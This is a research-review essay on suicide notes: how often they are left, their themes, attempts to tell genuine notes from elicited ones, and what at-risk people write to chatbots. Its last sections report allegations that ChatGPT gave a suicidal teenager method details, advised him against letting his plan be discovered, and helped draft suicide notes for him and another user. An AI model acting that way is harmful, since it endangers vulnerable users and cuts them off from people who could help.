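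One likely reason is that each judge could mark burden as clearly present, possibly present or absent, and the researchers counted "possibly" as present. A line like "you won't have to worry about me any more" (an invented example) might be counted this way. Joining all of a person's notes also gave the theme more chances to appear. The notes themselves may be unusual too. The researchers found only 80 people with notes among 2,272 suicides in the police files, or 3.5 percent, far below the usual share. Many notes must have been missing from those files, and the ones police kept could well have been longer or more explicit than the rest.

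The larger Chilean study shows how much the result depends on the question coders ask. Its notes came from the same archive and nearly the same period, so the writers were much the same, but it found "the benefit of others" or guilt in just 3 percent of notes, compared with 35 percent in the other study. Its coders were recording the reason for the suicide, and their categories add up to 100 percent, so each note evidently got only one. Someone who wrote mainly about a divorce, and added that the children would manage better alone, would count under relationships.

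Gunn and colleagues concluded that Joiner's theory may apply to only a small percentage of people who leave notes. The theory depends on the combination of burden and lack of belonging, so the low overlap between these themes seems to count against it. They occurred together in 4.2 percent of the Tasmanian notes and 17.5 percent of the Chilean texts, barely more than the about 3 and 15 percent expected by chance if they were unrelated.

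Still, people can feel like a burden without writing it down, especially in a hundred-word note to the person they believe they are burdening. The biographies partly address this problem, because they are not short farewell letters and burden was just as rare in them. But it is much easier for a biographer to learn from friends that someone was isolated than that the person privately felt like a burden, which may partly explain the gap between 90 and 15 percent.

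The rarity of the theme doesn't contradict Joiner's finding either. Suppose 12 in 100 people who died had written about being a burden, against 4 in 100 who survived. The theme would be three times as common among those who died, but still absent from 88 percent of their notes. Repeating the 2002 study's comparison would be a better way to challenge it. Fernández-Cabana and colleagues did not find the link with lethality, but 70 of their 80 cases fell into the same lethality class, which left little variation to explain. They also had no notes from survivors, so they couldn't repeat the comparison.

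Neither the Tasmanian nor the Chilean researchers found burden more often in older people's notes, although it seems a more natural theme at that age. Only 15 of the 80 Chileans were over 60. Cuperfain and colleagues did find that the Toronto notes centred on burden or guilt, along with mental illness, loneliness and poor physical health, but they reported themes rather than frequencies and had no younger writers for comparison.

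### Age, sex and country

Notes by older people tend to be less emotional. In Philadelphia, people aged 45 and over showed less feeling than younger ones and wrote more neutral notes. In Chile, positive emotion words made up 8.3 percent of the text among writers aged 30 or under, 5.7 percent in middle age and 3.7 percent after 60, while words about money became more common with age. In the larger Chilean sample, final wishes were more frequent from age 45 and requests for forgiveness up to age 25. The pattern is probably real, since it appears in studies from two countries half a century apart. A curt, practical note from a man of 75 may therefore be ordinary for his age.

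The link between marital status and hostility is less clear. Tuckman and colleagues found the most hostility among people who were separated or divorced. Ceballos-Espinoza and Chávez-Hernández found three times as much hostility among people who were married or in stable relationships as among single people. They took this as a sign that marriage in Chile was in crisis, but the notes are weak evidence for that. They treated each note as a separate case, so a hostile husband who left six notes would count six times. Of the 96 people, 36 had written more than one note, and those 36 wrote 143 of the 203 notes. The researchers also tested many themes against age, sex and marital status and reported 24 significant differences, some of which are likely due to chance.

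Differences between men's and women's notes are small and inconsistent. The theme of being a burden was more common in women's notes than in men's in Tasmania, but not in Chile. Fernández-Cabana and colleagues compared the sexes on the LIWC word categories and found only one difference, that women used more words about people. An earlier study of notes from Spain had found that women wrote longer notes with more words about emotion. The researchers suggest that differences between Chilean and Peninsular Spanish may explain the disagreement, but the Spanish sample was small, so chance could also explain it.

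Comparing countries is even harder, because studies of different countries usually use different codebooks. Apologies appear in three-quarters of the Northern Irish notes, but nobody has applied Foster's themes to the Chilean notes. Until someone does, a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two countries could easily come from the coding rather than from religion or manners.

### Most people leave no note

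All these findings describe a minority of the people who die by suicide. Ceballos-Espinoza and Chávez-Hernández cite earlier estimates that between 10 and 43 percent leave a note. For the United States in 2022, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported a note in 28.5 percent of the 37,491 suicides for which investigators had recorded some of the circumstances. If none of the other 7,426 people in the data left a note, the share falls to about 24 percent.

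Local figures vary more. *Who Leaves Suicide Notes?* (Cerel, Moore and colleagues, 2015) found notes in 18 percent of 2,936 suicides in one American state. The Athens study *Differences between suicide victims who leave notes and those who do not* (2012) found them in 26 percent. The German share, 42 percent, is near the top of the range.

Part of this variation depends on how thoroughly researchers searched and what they counted as a note. Carpenter, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Who leaves suicide notes?*, read the complete coroners' files on 533 people who died in Queensland in 2004. Thirty-nine percent had left a handwritten or electronic note. Including spoken statements to family raised the share to 61 percent. Some published figures are probably too low because some notes never reached the file. Others may be too high because a note helps a coroner classify a death as suicide, so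 some suicides without a note will have been recorded as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent and left out of the count.

Researchers disagree about whether people who leave notes resemble others who die by suicide. If they do, the notes are a reasonable sample of suicidal thinking. In Germany, Lang and colleagues found that people who left notes were more often women, less often married, and more often ill or in a financial or relationship crisis. They less often had a history of alcohol abuse.

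Those differences could distort the themes found in notes. If people going through a break-up are more likely to write a note, break-ups will be more common in notes than among suicides in general. But people who left notes may only seem to have had more crises, because investigators often learn about a debt or a failing relationship from the note itself. Interviews with relatives reduce this problem but can't remove it.

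American researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether people who leave suicide notes differ from others who die by suicide. Cerel and colleagues found no difference in demographics or circumstances, and called notes "uncommon and not systematic". Stack and Rockett, in *Are suicide note writers representative of all suicides?*, compared 9,048 people who left notes with 21,522 who did not, across 17 states, and found differences on 30 of 39 variables. They advised caution about generalising from notes. In Queensland, Carpenter and colleagues found few differences.

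Sample size explains much of this conflict. For a characteristic that about half the people share, a gap of just over 1 percentage point would be statistically significant in Stack and Rockett's data, but the gap would have to be almost 5 points in Cerel's data and almost 9 points in the Queensland data. The smaller studies could have missed most of the differences that the larger one found, and many of those differences could be too small to matter.

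The size of a difference is therefore more informative than its statistical significance. *Sexual and gender identity and note-leaving among adult suicide decedents* (O'Rourke, Hilley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 98,515 adult suicides in 37 American states. It reported odds ratios, adjusted for other characteristics, which compare the odds of leaving a note in two groups.

| Group | Compared with | Odds of leaving a note |
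|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | No high school diploma | 2.24 times |
| Gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender | Others | 1.51 times |
| Women | Men | 1.33 times |
| Alcohol problem | No alcohol problem | 0.81 times |
| Hispanic | White | 0.77 times |
| Black | White | 0.58 times |

Education makes the largest difference. If 20 percent of people without a high school diploma left a note, an odds ratio of 2.24 would mean about 36 percent of otherwise similar graduates did. The figure for sexual and gender minorities is much less certain, because sexual orientation was unknown for most people and the researchers estimated it statistically. The differences by race may partly reflect how thoroughly officials investigate a death, since a note on a phone that nobody unlocks will not be in the data. Xiao, Bi and colleagues, in *Decoding Suicide Decedent Profiles and Signs of Suicidal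 Intent*, found similar gaps in 306,800 American suicides from 2003 to 2020, and warn that officials may investigate the deaths of Black and Hispanic people less thoroughly.

The result was the opposite in the Queensland study, where women seemed less likely than men to leave a note of any kind. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may come from counting spoken statements as notes. Among those who left something, women had about three and a half times men's odds of writing by hand rather than speaking. Excluding spoken statements would therefore remove more men than women from the count and could reverse the result.

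Studies disagree on whether people who leave suicide notes are more or less likely to have a mental illness than those who die by suicide without leaving one. People who left notes in Athens were less likely to have a psychiatric history. A 1998 study from Hong Kong by Ho, Yip and colleagues found the same, according to Carpenter and colleagues. O'Rourke and colleagues found practically no difference in the United States. Xiao and colleagues sorted their cases into five profiles and found that notes were most common among people with both mental health and substance problems, 35 percent of whom left one. Diagnosis and access to treatment differ so much between these places that in some of them "no psychiatric history" may mean only that a person never saw a doctor.

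In Xiao's largest profile, which covered almost a third of the deaths, only 25 percent of people left a note, the lowest rate of any profile. These people were often older and rural, and few had a known mental illness. They were the least likely to have told anyone of their intent in the last month (14 percent, compared with 29 percent of those with mental health and substance problems). Xiao and colleagues call them close to an "invisible" risk group. They name the profile after physical health problems, though only 24 percent of its members had such a problem on record. Because the researchers had to code missing information as "no", some of these people may have left signs that no investigator wrote down, though others probably gave no sign that anyone could have noticed.

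## Do the coded features separate suicidal writers from others?

Foster found expressions of love in 60 percent of the Northern Irish notes, but people who aren't suicidal also tell their families that they love them. To determine whether expressing love is a sign of suicidal intent, researchers also need to know what share of letters by non-suicidal people contain the same theme.

The likelihood ratio from the detector example divides the first share by the second. Suppose 50 percent of ordinary letters home express love, an invented figure. The ratio is then 60 divided by 50, or 1.2. In a mix of 100 suicide notes and 100 ordinary letters, 110 texts would express love, and 60 of those would be suicide notes. A reader who called any one of the 110 a suicide note would be right about 55 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

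A much rarer theme can be better evidence. Suppose 10 of 100 suicide notes but only 1 of 100 letters say who should have the writer's watch. The ratio is 10, and ten of the eleven texts with that theme are notes, but the other 90 notes don't contain it.

The ratio also depends on the comparison group, so we can't say how well a theme separates suicidal writers from others without specifying who the others are. Expressions of love would separate suicide notes very well from complaint letters, but they would be more common in love letters than in suicide notes. Much of the research has used the same comparison group of 33 healthy American men.

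### Thirty-three pairs of notes

Shneidman and Farberow published the collection in 1957. Its 33 genuine notes, written from 1945 to 1953, came from the Los Angeles coroner's files. The researchers matched each writer with a non-suicidal man who was within five years of his age and had a job at a similar level. They asked these men to write the note they would leave if they were going to take their own lives. All 66 men were white, Protestant, born in the United States and aged 25 to 59.

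The researchers also screened the volunteers. If a man seemed disturbed or inclined to morbid thoughts, they asked him to write about the happiest day of his life instead and threw the result away, according to *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing* (Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues, 2010).

Shneidman and Farberow noticed that the genuine notes contained more instructions than those written by volunteers. They reasoned that a man who expects to be dead tomorrow leaves instructions because he has accepted that someone else will have to do things like pay the milkman. In their view, a volunteer can imagine despair but doesn't go on to imagine the household without him, a step they call "converting his fantasy into the 'reality' of imminent absence" (quoted in Ioannou and Debowska).

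Jones and Bennell (2007) tested this idea and others in *The Development and Validation of Statistical Prediction Rules* by measuring nine features in all 66 notes. The coder did not know which notes were genuine. Four features differed significantly between the genuine notes and the others. The table shows those four and three that did not.

| Feature | Genuine notes | Elicited notes | Significant difference |
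|---|---|---|---|
| Words per note | 105 | 65 | Yes |
| Words per sentence | 13.4 | 16.9 | Yes |
| Expressions of positive feeling per note | 3.9 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Instructions per note | 2.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Nouns, as a share of all words | 13.6% | 11.9% | No |
| Notes that explain the suicide | 26 of 33 | 27 of 33 | No |
| Notes that attribute events to fate or circumstances | 15 of 30 | 13 of 29 | No |

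The genuine notes contained twice as many instructions as the elicited ones, but they were also 63 percent longer. Per hundred words, the genuine notes averaged about 2.0 instructions and the elicited ones 1.6, a much smaller gap. Adjusting for length may go too far, since having a lot to arrange is one reason to write a long note.

A theme can be common in suicide notes and still do little to distinguish genuine notes from elicited ones. Explanations appear in 79 percent of the genuine notes and 82 percent of the elicited ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.96. Ioannou and Debowska similarly found that the most familiar themes, which were apologies, expressions of love and praise for the writer's partner, were central to the genuine and elicited notes taken together. The men who wrote the elicited notes were not suicidal, but they evidently knew that a suicide note is expected to include an apology.

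### A formula with two features

Jones and Bennell next looked for the combination of features that best separated genuine notes from elicited ones. Their preferred formula used only sentence length and positive feeling, and they reported an "accuracy score" of .82 for it. This score is the area under a curve (AUC), the probability that the formula will rank a randomly chosen genuine note as more genuine than a randomly chosen elicited one. Guessing would give an AUC of .5. The AUC is not the share of notes classified correctly, which was 68 percent when the researchers tested each note with the formula fitted to all the others.

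At the best cut-off, the formula correctly classified 73 percent of the elicited notes and misclassified 27 percent of the genuine ones as elicited. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.7, which is useful but modest.

Bennell, Jones and Taylor (2011), in *Determining the Authenticity of Suicide Notes*, refitted the formula on 46 of the notes and tried it on the other 20. The new version was:

score = 0.57 − 0.10 × (average words per sentence) + 0.29 × (expressions of positive feeling)

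A higher score means the note is more likely to be genuine. Each additional affectionate remark multiplies the odds by about 1.34, and each additional word in the average sentence cuts them by about a tenth. For example, a hypothetical note with ten-word sentences and four affectionate remarks scores 0.73, which means the odds that it is genuine are about two to one. With one such remark instead of four, the odds fall to slightly worse than even. On the 20 notes, the AUC was .73. This may overstate how well the score separates genuine notes from others, because the two features were chosen using all 66 notes, including those 20.

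People did worse than the formula. Bennell and colleagues asked 50 students to judge whether the 20 notes were genuine, after telling half of them that genuine notes have shorter sentences and more positive feeling. Both halves performed at chance. In a second experiment with 97 students, those without training had an AUC of .45. Students told to use only these two features reached .57, and worked examples with feedback raised this to .64. Adding exact numerical cut-offs lowered it to .55, partly because some of the cut-offs fit these notes poorly.

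Of the untrained students, 88 percent thought that giving a reason was more typical of genuine notes, although it is equally common in both kinds. The researchers had excluded anyone who had attempted suicide or was close to someone who had, so these were unusually inexperienced readers. But experience may not help much. Bennell and colleagues cite a study by Snook and Mercer in which police officers judged 30 notes and also performed at chance.

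### Professionals against algorithms

Clinicians did somewhat better. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes* (Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues, 2008), five mental health professionals classified the 66 notes correctly 71 percent of the time. The best algorithm was right 78 percent of the time, but the difference of about five notes was not statistically significant.

The 2010 study repeated the contest with more people. The 11 professionals were psychiatrists, emergency physicians with mental health training and psychiatric social workers, and the 31 trainees were doctors specialising in psychiatry. Each person judged whether each note was genuine or elicited. The accuracy figures in the paper's abstract differ from those in its results table.

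| | Abstract | Results table |
|---|---|---|
| 31 psychiatric trainees | 49% | 51.0% |
| 11 mental health professionals | 63% | 60.9% |
| Best algorithm | 78% | 74.4% |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 78 percent matches the best result from 2008, so it may be left over from the earlier study, but that is a guess. In both sets of figures, the trainees were about as accurate as chance, and the best algorithm was more accurate than the professionals.

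The results table lists ten algorithms, including decision trees, rule learners and a naive Bayes classifier. Pestian and colleagues estimated their accuracy by bootstrapping. The computer drew 66 notes at random from the full set of 66, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some notes were drawn several times and about 24, on average, were never drawn. It trained the algorithm on this sample and tested it on all 66 notes. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each estimate and made 25 estimates. Because many of the test notes had also been used for training, they applied a standard correction that lowers the score.

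The 25 estimates were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for the best algorithm. On this basis, the researchers reported that nine of the ten algorithms were significantly better than the professionals. One of the nine was ahead by 1.4 points, or about one of the 66 notes. The small standard deviation shows that the procedure gives consistent results on these notes, but not that the algorithm would do equally well on others. With only 66 notes, an accuracy of 74 percent has a sampling error of roughly ten points in either direction. The best algorithm probably beat these professionals on these notes, but the size of its advantage elsewhere is unknown.

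The algorithm may also have partly memorised the collection. The researchers started with 1,063 features and kept 66 for each training sample, as many as there were notes. When they trained the best algorithm on the whole collection, it misclassified only four notes, an accuracy of 94 percent on texts it had already seen.

### Names, commas and numbers

The best algorithm was a logistic model tree, a decision tree that ends in weighted formulas. On these notes the tree had no branches, so it was in effect one formula with 14 features, none of which was an emotion or a theme. Singular proper nouns had by far the largest weight (9.61) and counted toward a note being genuine. Symbols (2.83) and numbers (1.17) also counted toward it, while a high reading grade (−4.4) and commas (−2.35) counted against it.

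These features make sense because the men who died were writing to real people about real debts and addresses, while the volunteers had to invent a reason to write. Genuine notes contained 1.1 numbers on average, against 0.2 in elicited ones. But the formula would also classify a made-up line like "Ruth – Ed still has our $20" as genuine, although it could be a note about groceries. The formula may therefore largely distinguish real correspondence from a writing exercise.

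Pestian and colleagues suggested that the people read for content while the algorithms used structure. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the features available to each. In the 2008 study, the professionals relied mainly on the emotions expressed in the notes, yet the best algorithm did worse when the researchers added emotion codes to its data.

Jones and Bennell appear to have found the opposite in the same 66 notes, but the two groups of researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest because they defined structure differently. Jones and Bennell's four structural features classified only 50 percent of the notes correctly, and their five content features 59 percent. The structural features were sentence length and the shares of nouns, verbs and verbs about thinking. Jones and Bennell did not count names, commas or numbers, and they classed the length of a note as content.

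One coded theme did stand out in the 2008 study. About 20 percent of the genuine writers gave away possessions, and none of the 33 volunteers did. The zero makes the calculated likelihood ratio infinite, but the true ratio could be only a little over 2, because finding no cases among 33 volunteers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent. The theme still fits Shneidman and Farberow's idea better than anything else in these studies, since people rarely give away things they expect to need.

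Pestian and colleagues acknowledged that 66 notes is a low number, but they knew of no other collection suited to this kind of test. The collection's narrowness is at least as serious a problem. It includes no women or teenagers, and sentence length and punctuation depend heavily on the writer's schooling and when the writer lived. Jones and Bennell were already worried about the age of the notes in 2007, and the genuine ones are now more than 70 years old.

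Because Shneidman and Farberow screened out anyone with morbid thoughts, they compared men who died by suicide with unusually untroubled men. A clinician or a chatbot mostly has to distinguish people in immediate danger from people who are miserable, frightened or grieving but not about to act, and the collection doesn't include that second group.

### Other people's writing

In *Automatic Identification of Suicide Notes from Linguistic and Sentiment Features*, Schoene and Dethlefs (2016) compared 142 genuine suicide notes with 142 online posts about being in love and 142 about depression and loneliness. Their best model sorted the texts into the three groups with 86.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. They described this as more than four points better than Jones and Bennell's 82 percent, but that figure was an AUC of .82 on a different task, not an accuracy.

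The depression posts are a more realistic comparison than the notes of cheerful volunteers, but they also differ from the suicide notes in ways unrelated to suicide. The strongest sign of a suicide note was an endearment, which included opening with "Dear", a normal start to a letter but unusual in a forum post. Another sign was the use of symbols such as "&" for "and". Some of the notes were as much as 60 years old, and all the posts came from one website. A model could therefore do well here by recognising old letters, and the researchers said that a comparison with online suicide notes would be appropriate.

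*Paradoxical positivity*, by Leavitt, Hong and Walker, compared suicide notes by 38 people who died by suicide with 38 blog texts about depression, 38 about suicidal thoughts and 38 about food. The notes had fewer words indicating distress than the blogs about depression or suicidal thoughts, and more positive emotion words than any of the three groups of blogs. A program that ranked these texts by distressed language would have placed the people who died below many of the bloggers.

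The researchers suggest that distress may fall once a person has decided to die. A simpler explanation is that most notes are letters to family, while blogs are written for strangers.

The most direct test of whether affection is distinctive of suicide notes is to compare them with ordinary letters. Osgood and Walker did this in 1959, using notes from Shneidman's larger collection and letters to friends and relatives. The suicide notes contained more demands and requests, but fewer positive remarks about people. Whether positive feeling points toward or away from suicide therefore depends on the comparison. It is more common in suicide notes than in elicited notes or food blogs, but less common than in letters to friends.

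### People who died and people who survived

Comparing notes by people who died by suicide with notes by people who survived an attempt is a harder and more relevant test, because both groups wrote in earnest. Joiner and colleagues made this comparison and found a stronger sense of being a burden in the notes by people who died. However, survival is an imperfect measure of intent, since it also depends on luck and how soon help arrives.

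In 2007, Handelman and Lester used the word-counting program LIWC to compare notes by people who died by suicide with notes by people who survived an attempt. The notes by people who died contained more references to other people, more positive emotion words and more future-tense verbs, but fewer metaphysical references, such as words about religion.

In *A content analysis of online suicide notes*, Synnott, Ioannou and colleagues tried to repeat the comparison with 100 notes posted on a website between 2007 and 2014. They did not know what had happened to the writers, so they assumed that a writer had died if no new post appeared for at least two years after the note, and had attempted suicide and survived if the writer posted again.

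Both assumptions are doubtful. Someone may leave such a website because their life has improved, and someone who posts again may never have attempted suicide, or may have died later. Synnott and colleagues in effect compared 50 people who stopped posting with 50 who continued. They admit that they could not confirm any of the deaths and call this a methodological flaw.

Saying goodbye was the most common theme in both groups, at 41.3 percent among those who stopped and 44 percent among those who carried on. The likelihood ratio is about 0.94, so a goodbye did not help distinguish the groups. The 41.3 percent can't be exactly right, because any share of 50 notes is an even whole-number percentage. For the remaining themes, the researchers mostly looked at which ones clustered on each side of a plot, which doesn't test whether a difference could be due to chance.

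Two other studies make the answer less clear. In *A content analysis of suicidal notes*, Fekete, Eklics and colleagues compared 113 notes from Hungary by people who died, people who survived and people who were not suicidal. They found five significant differences between the first two groups. In *Content Analysis of Suicide Notes as a Test of the Motivational Component*, Rogers, Bromley and colleagues (2007) sorted the motives in 40 notes and found more relational motives among people who died. The table compares notes by people who died, or whom researchers presumed dead, with the others. A dash means no comparable result.

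| Theme | Handelman and Lester | Synnott and colleagues | Fekete and colleagues | Rogers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | More | Fewer references | – | More relational motives |
| Religion or an afterlife | Less | More | – | – |
| Feelings | More positive emotion | More positive reflections | Less expression of feelings | – |
| Anger or blame | – | Less anger | More blame of others | – |

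Every row with more than one result contains a conflict or at least some tension. Positive feeling has the best support, though the Hungarian result doesn't fit well with it. Part of the disagreement must come from the methods, since a program that counts pronouns and a person who codes motives can both report "references to others" but measure different things. The online notes were also public, so their writers may have had strangers in mind. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, because the samples are small and many features were compared, and none is reliable enough to use in judging a living person.

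### Is the note genuine, or is the person in danger?

Jones and Bennell designed their formula for police, who may need to know whether a note found with a body is genuine or was forged to hide a killing. Pestian and colleagues wanted a tool to help emergency departments estimate whether a patient would attempt suicide again, and they called their result an important step toward one.

Distinguishing genuine suicide notes from ones written by healthy volunteers as a task is a smaller advance than it sounds, because nobody in an emergency department needs to make that distinction. The formulas could also mislead anyone who used them to judge danger. A person with firm suicidal intent who wrote in long, well-punctuated sentences, with no names and little affection, would score as not genuine. A short, loving message about who was collecting the children and when could score as genuine even if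 the writer was safe.

Like the 2011 collection, the 66 notes contain no information about what happened to distressed people afterwards. To learn this, researchers would have to follow many distressed writers for months and compare those who later attempted suicide with those who did not.

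## What do people at risk of suicide write to chatbots?

Chatbot companies hold months of writing by very large numbers of distressed people, but they have published little about it. The best-known figures are from OpenAI, which estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

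That is about one user in 670 and one message in 2,000. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that the first figure came to about 1.2 million people a week. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* put the number at 1.35 million. NPR had to use the same percentage from the year before, so the increase came entirely from a higher user count of 900 million.

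### What OpenAI counted

The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. An invented message like "I've picked the day" should count, but "I can't picture next year with me in it" should not. The figure for messages is broader and could include both. The share of users who express any suicidal thoughts in a week is therefore probably higher than 0.15 percent. Because the two figures use different definitions, dividing one by the other won't show how many such messages a person sends.

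A weekly figure also isn't enough to work out the yearly total. That total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people wrote such things every week, to over 60 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI published nothing that would narrow this range.

False alarms create the larger uncertainty. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it has to accept some wrong flags to catch a useful share of these conversations, and it compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that 0.10 percent of users really express intent and the system finds 80 percent of them. Wrongly flagging just 0.07 percent of everyone else would bring the total to 0.15 percent, and almost half the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected its estimate for such errors, or how it had treated a novelist's scene or a question about a suicidal friend.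 Missed cases would make the estimate too low. The company warned that its figures "may change materially".

Still, the order of magnitude is useful. The message figure is one-twentieth of the 1 percent base rate in the invented detector example, even though it includes hints. It also seems low next to a survey finding, cited by Platformer, that 12.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024. The comparison is rough because the survey figure covers a whole year, one country and ideation of any kind. But it suggests that most people with suicidal thoughts don't state a plan to ChatGPT in a typical week.

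No company seems to have published a newer estimate. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a small model that scans conversations for possible suicidal ideation and shows the user a banner with sources of help. Anthropic did not report how often the banner appears. A count of banners would overstate the number of people at risk, because the model also flags fictional scenarios about suicide.

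### Six kinds of message

People at risk of suicide use chatbots for different things, and their messages often have an innocent explanation if judged by wording alone. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the person is doing | Example | Another reason to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing suicidal thoughts | "Some nights I think about ending my life" | Describing a character in a story |
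| Testing the reaction | "What would you say to someone who'd had enough?" | Worry about a friend |
| Asking for information | "How long does a new antidepressant take to help?" | A new prescription |
| Asking for help with a note | "Make this letter to my parents kinder" | Moving abroad |
| Saying goodbye | "Thanks for everything, you've been good company" | Cancelling a subscription |
| Discussing something else | "Shorten my cover letter" | Needing a job |

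Anthropic instead sorts its test messages by how clear the risk is. Some are clearly concerning. Others are benign, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, or ambiguous, such as fiction and indirect expressions of distress. Most rows of the table could fall into any of these three groups, depending on what else the person has written.

### One log of nearly 1,800 pages

The fullest account of how these messages mix concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst who died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Five months later, her best friend found a long record of conversations with ChatGPT on Sophie's laptop. Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described them in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025) and later shared the log with NPR. The family chose not to sue, so Reiley and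 NPR's reporters, rather than lawyers, decided what to quote.

Sophie mostly used ChatGPT as an assistant, asking it for recipes, edits to her CV and cover letters, and names for a puppy. She also had it play a therapist called Harry, whom she asked about sleep, medication and a calming morning routine. She told Harry that she had intermittent suicidal thoughts, which she felt were getting in the way of her recovery, and asked what to do. Around early November 2024 she wrote that she was planning to end her life after Thanksgiving but really didn't want to, because of what it would do to her family.

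That message is an extremely explicit disclosure, but it also contains a strong reason to live. She died about two months after the holiday she had named, so a reader who treated that date as a deadline would have relaxed too early.

ChatGPT urged her to contact someone and, at another point, recommended the 988 crisis line. NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted it. She wrote that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to. (A separate study, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), is about the point in a conversation where someone turns down a suggestion of this kind.)

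NPR's headline is a little too strong. According to Reiley's essay, Sophie did tell her parents in December that she was suicidal, but she described the crisis as passing and told them not to worry. Her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Sophie therefore gave ChatGPT a more alarming account of the crisis than she gave her parents.

According to Reiley's essay, Sophie also asked ChatGPT to improve her suicide note so that it would hurt her parents less. NPR instead reports that ChatGPT refused at first but eventually wrote the note she left. Reiley thought the note did not sound like her daughter. Anyone who coded it would partly be coding ChatGPT's prose, a problem that none of the older collections had. The request is better evidence of intent than the polished text, because few people other than fiction writers ask for a suicide note without some thought of needing one.

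OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts.

### A break-up and a joke

Austin Gordon's messages, quoted in 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*, would have been much harder to interpret. He began using ChatGPT in early 2023 for silly stories, inside jokes and trivia. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, to see how it would answer. That test was playful and not about suicide, but people who test a chatbot with a remark about death may sound just as casual, and a reader won't be able to tell their motive from the text either.

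By 2025 Gordon was confiding in ChatGPT. After breaking up with his partner, Megan Jones, he wrote that he was still in love with her and wanted her back, although he knew it was probably a bad idea. The message doesn't mention suicide, and many people probably send similar ones after a breakup. Gordon died by suicide at 40. He left Jones a letter telling her that she was the love of his life, much like the affectionate notes in the older collections. 404 Media reports his emotional reliance on ChatGPT as an allegation.

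He addressed his goodbye to a person, and so did Sophie, though ChatGPT helped her with the wording. Two cases are far too few to show that people rarely say goodbye to a chatbot, but they fit the pattern of suicide notes, which have always been mostly letters to family and partners.

### The case in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Tuquero (2025) reports in PolitiFact that he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and history. In March, he told the chatbot that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother, who knew only what Adam chose to show him. The message appears in parts of the transcripts that his family released.

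Much of the other public information about his messages comes from the lawsuit his parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that he disclosed suicidal thoughts that December and asked about methods, and that ChatGPT supplied details. They also allege that he later wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, and that ChatGPT advised him against letting that happen. If the lawsuit quotes him accurately, this is the clearest request for rescue in any of these cases, although he didn't use the word "help" in it.

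Adam's parents also say that ChatGPT helped him write the first draft of a suicide note, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. Tuquero says the chatbot offered this help, whereas Sophie asked for hers. The family found no note after Adam's death, and his father searched Adam's iPhone for answers, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. An investigator who looked only for a paper note would have counted Adam among the majority who leave no note.

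OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that Adam had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that the lawsuit quotes selected passages that need more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check whether the family's excerpts are representative.

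Independent counts don't settle the matter. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) summarises a Washington Post analysis that found 74 warnings about suicide in Adam's account. This is lower than OpenAI's number, perhaps because a warning about suicide differs from a referral to a trusted person. The Post's data came from the family's lawyers.

### Short messages over many weeks

Nobody seems to have published figures on how long these messages typically are, but the quoted ones are short. Reiley's essay includes five of Sophie's messages to Harry, which are 5 to 30 words long and average 16. Adam's message about his only friend has 32 words as quoted. The genuine notes in the Cincinnati collection averaged 102 words. Six messages picked for publication are poor evidence of the average length, since short messages are easier to quote, but most chat messages are probably shorter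 than a note.

ChatGPT answered Adam's 32 words with 384, twelve times as many. According to the complaint, as Fortune (2025) reported, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. These often-repeated totals don't show how much of the talk was harmful. A chatbot that writes twelve words for every one it receives will mention almost any shared topic more often than the user does, and every referral to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by its full name would also count as a mention.

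The complaint contains the only detailed figures on how one person's messages built up over time. According to the complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If nearly all of them fell between December and Adam's death, they averaged about 20 a week, so some weeks must have had well over 20 and the rise was probably not steady. The systems gave 181 of the messages confidence scores above 50 percent but only 23 scores above 90 percent, so even in a case this severe, most flagged messages were uncertain when taken individually.

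Sophie's disclosures were also spread over months and mixed with everyday tasks. Someone who read only the cover letters in the log would have seen a capable woman looking for work. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in August 2025, when it wrote that a person might express suicidal intent in one chat and start another later. In 2026, it described "safety summaries" that carry relevant context forward, with clinicians advising on when to create one and how long to use it. OpenAI didn't report in either post how often a disclosure spans several conversations, which only the companies could measure.

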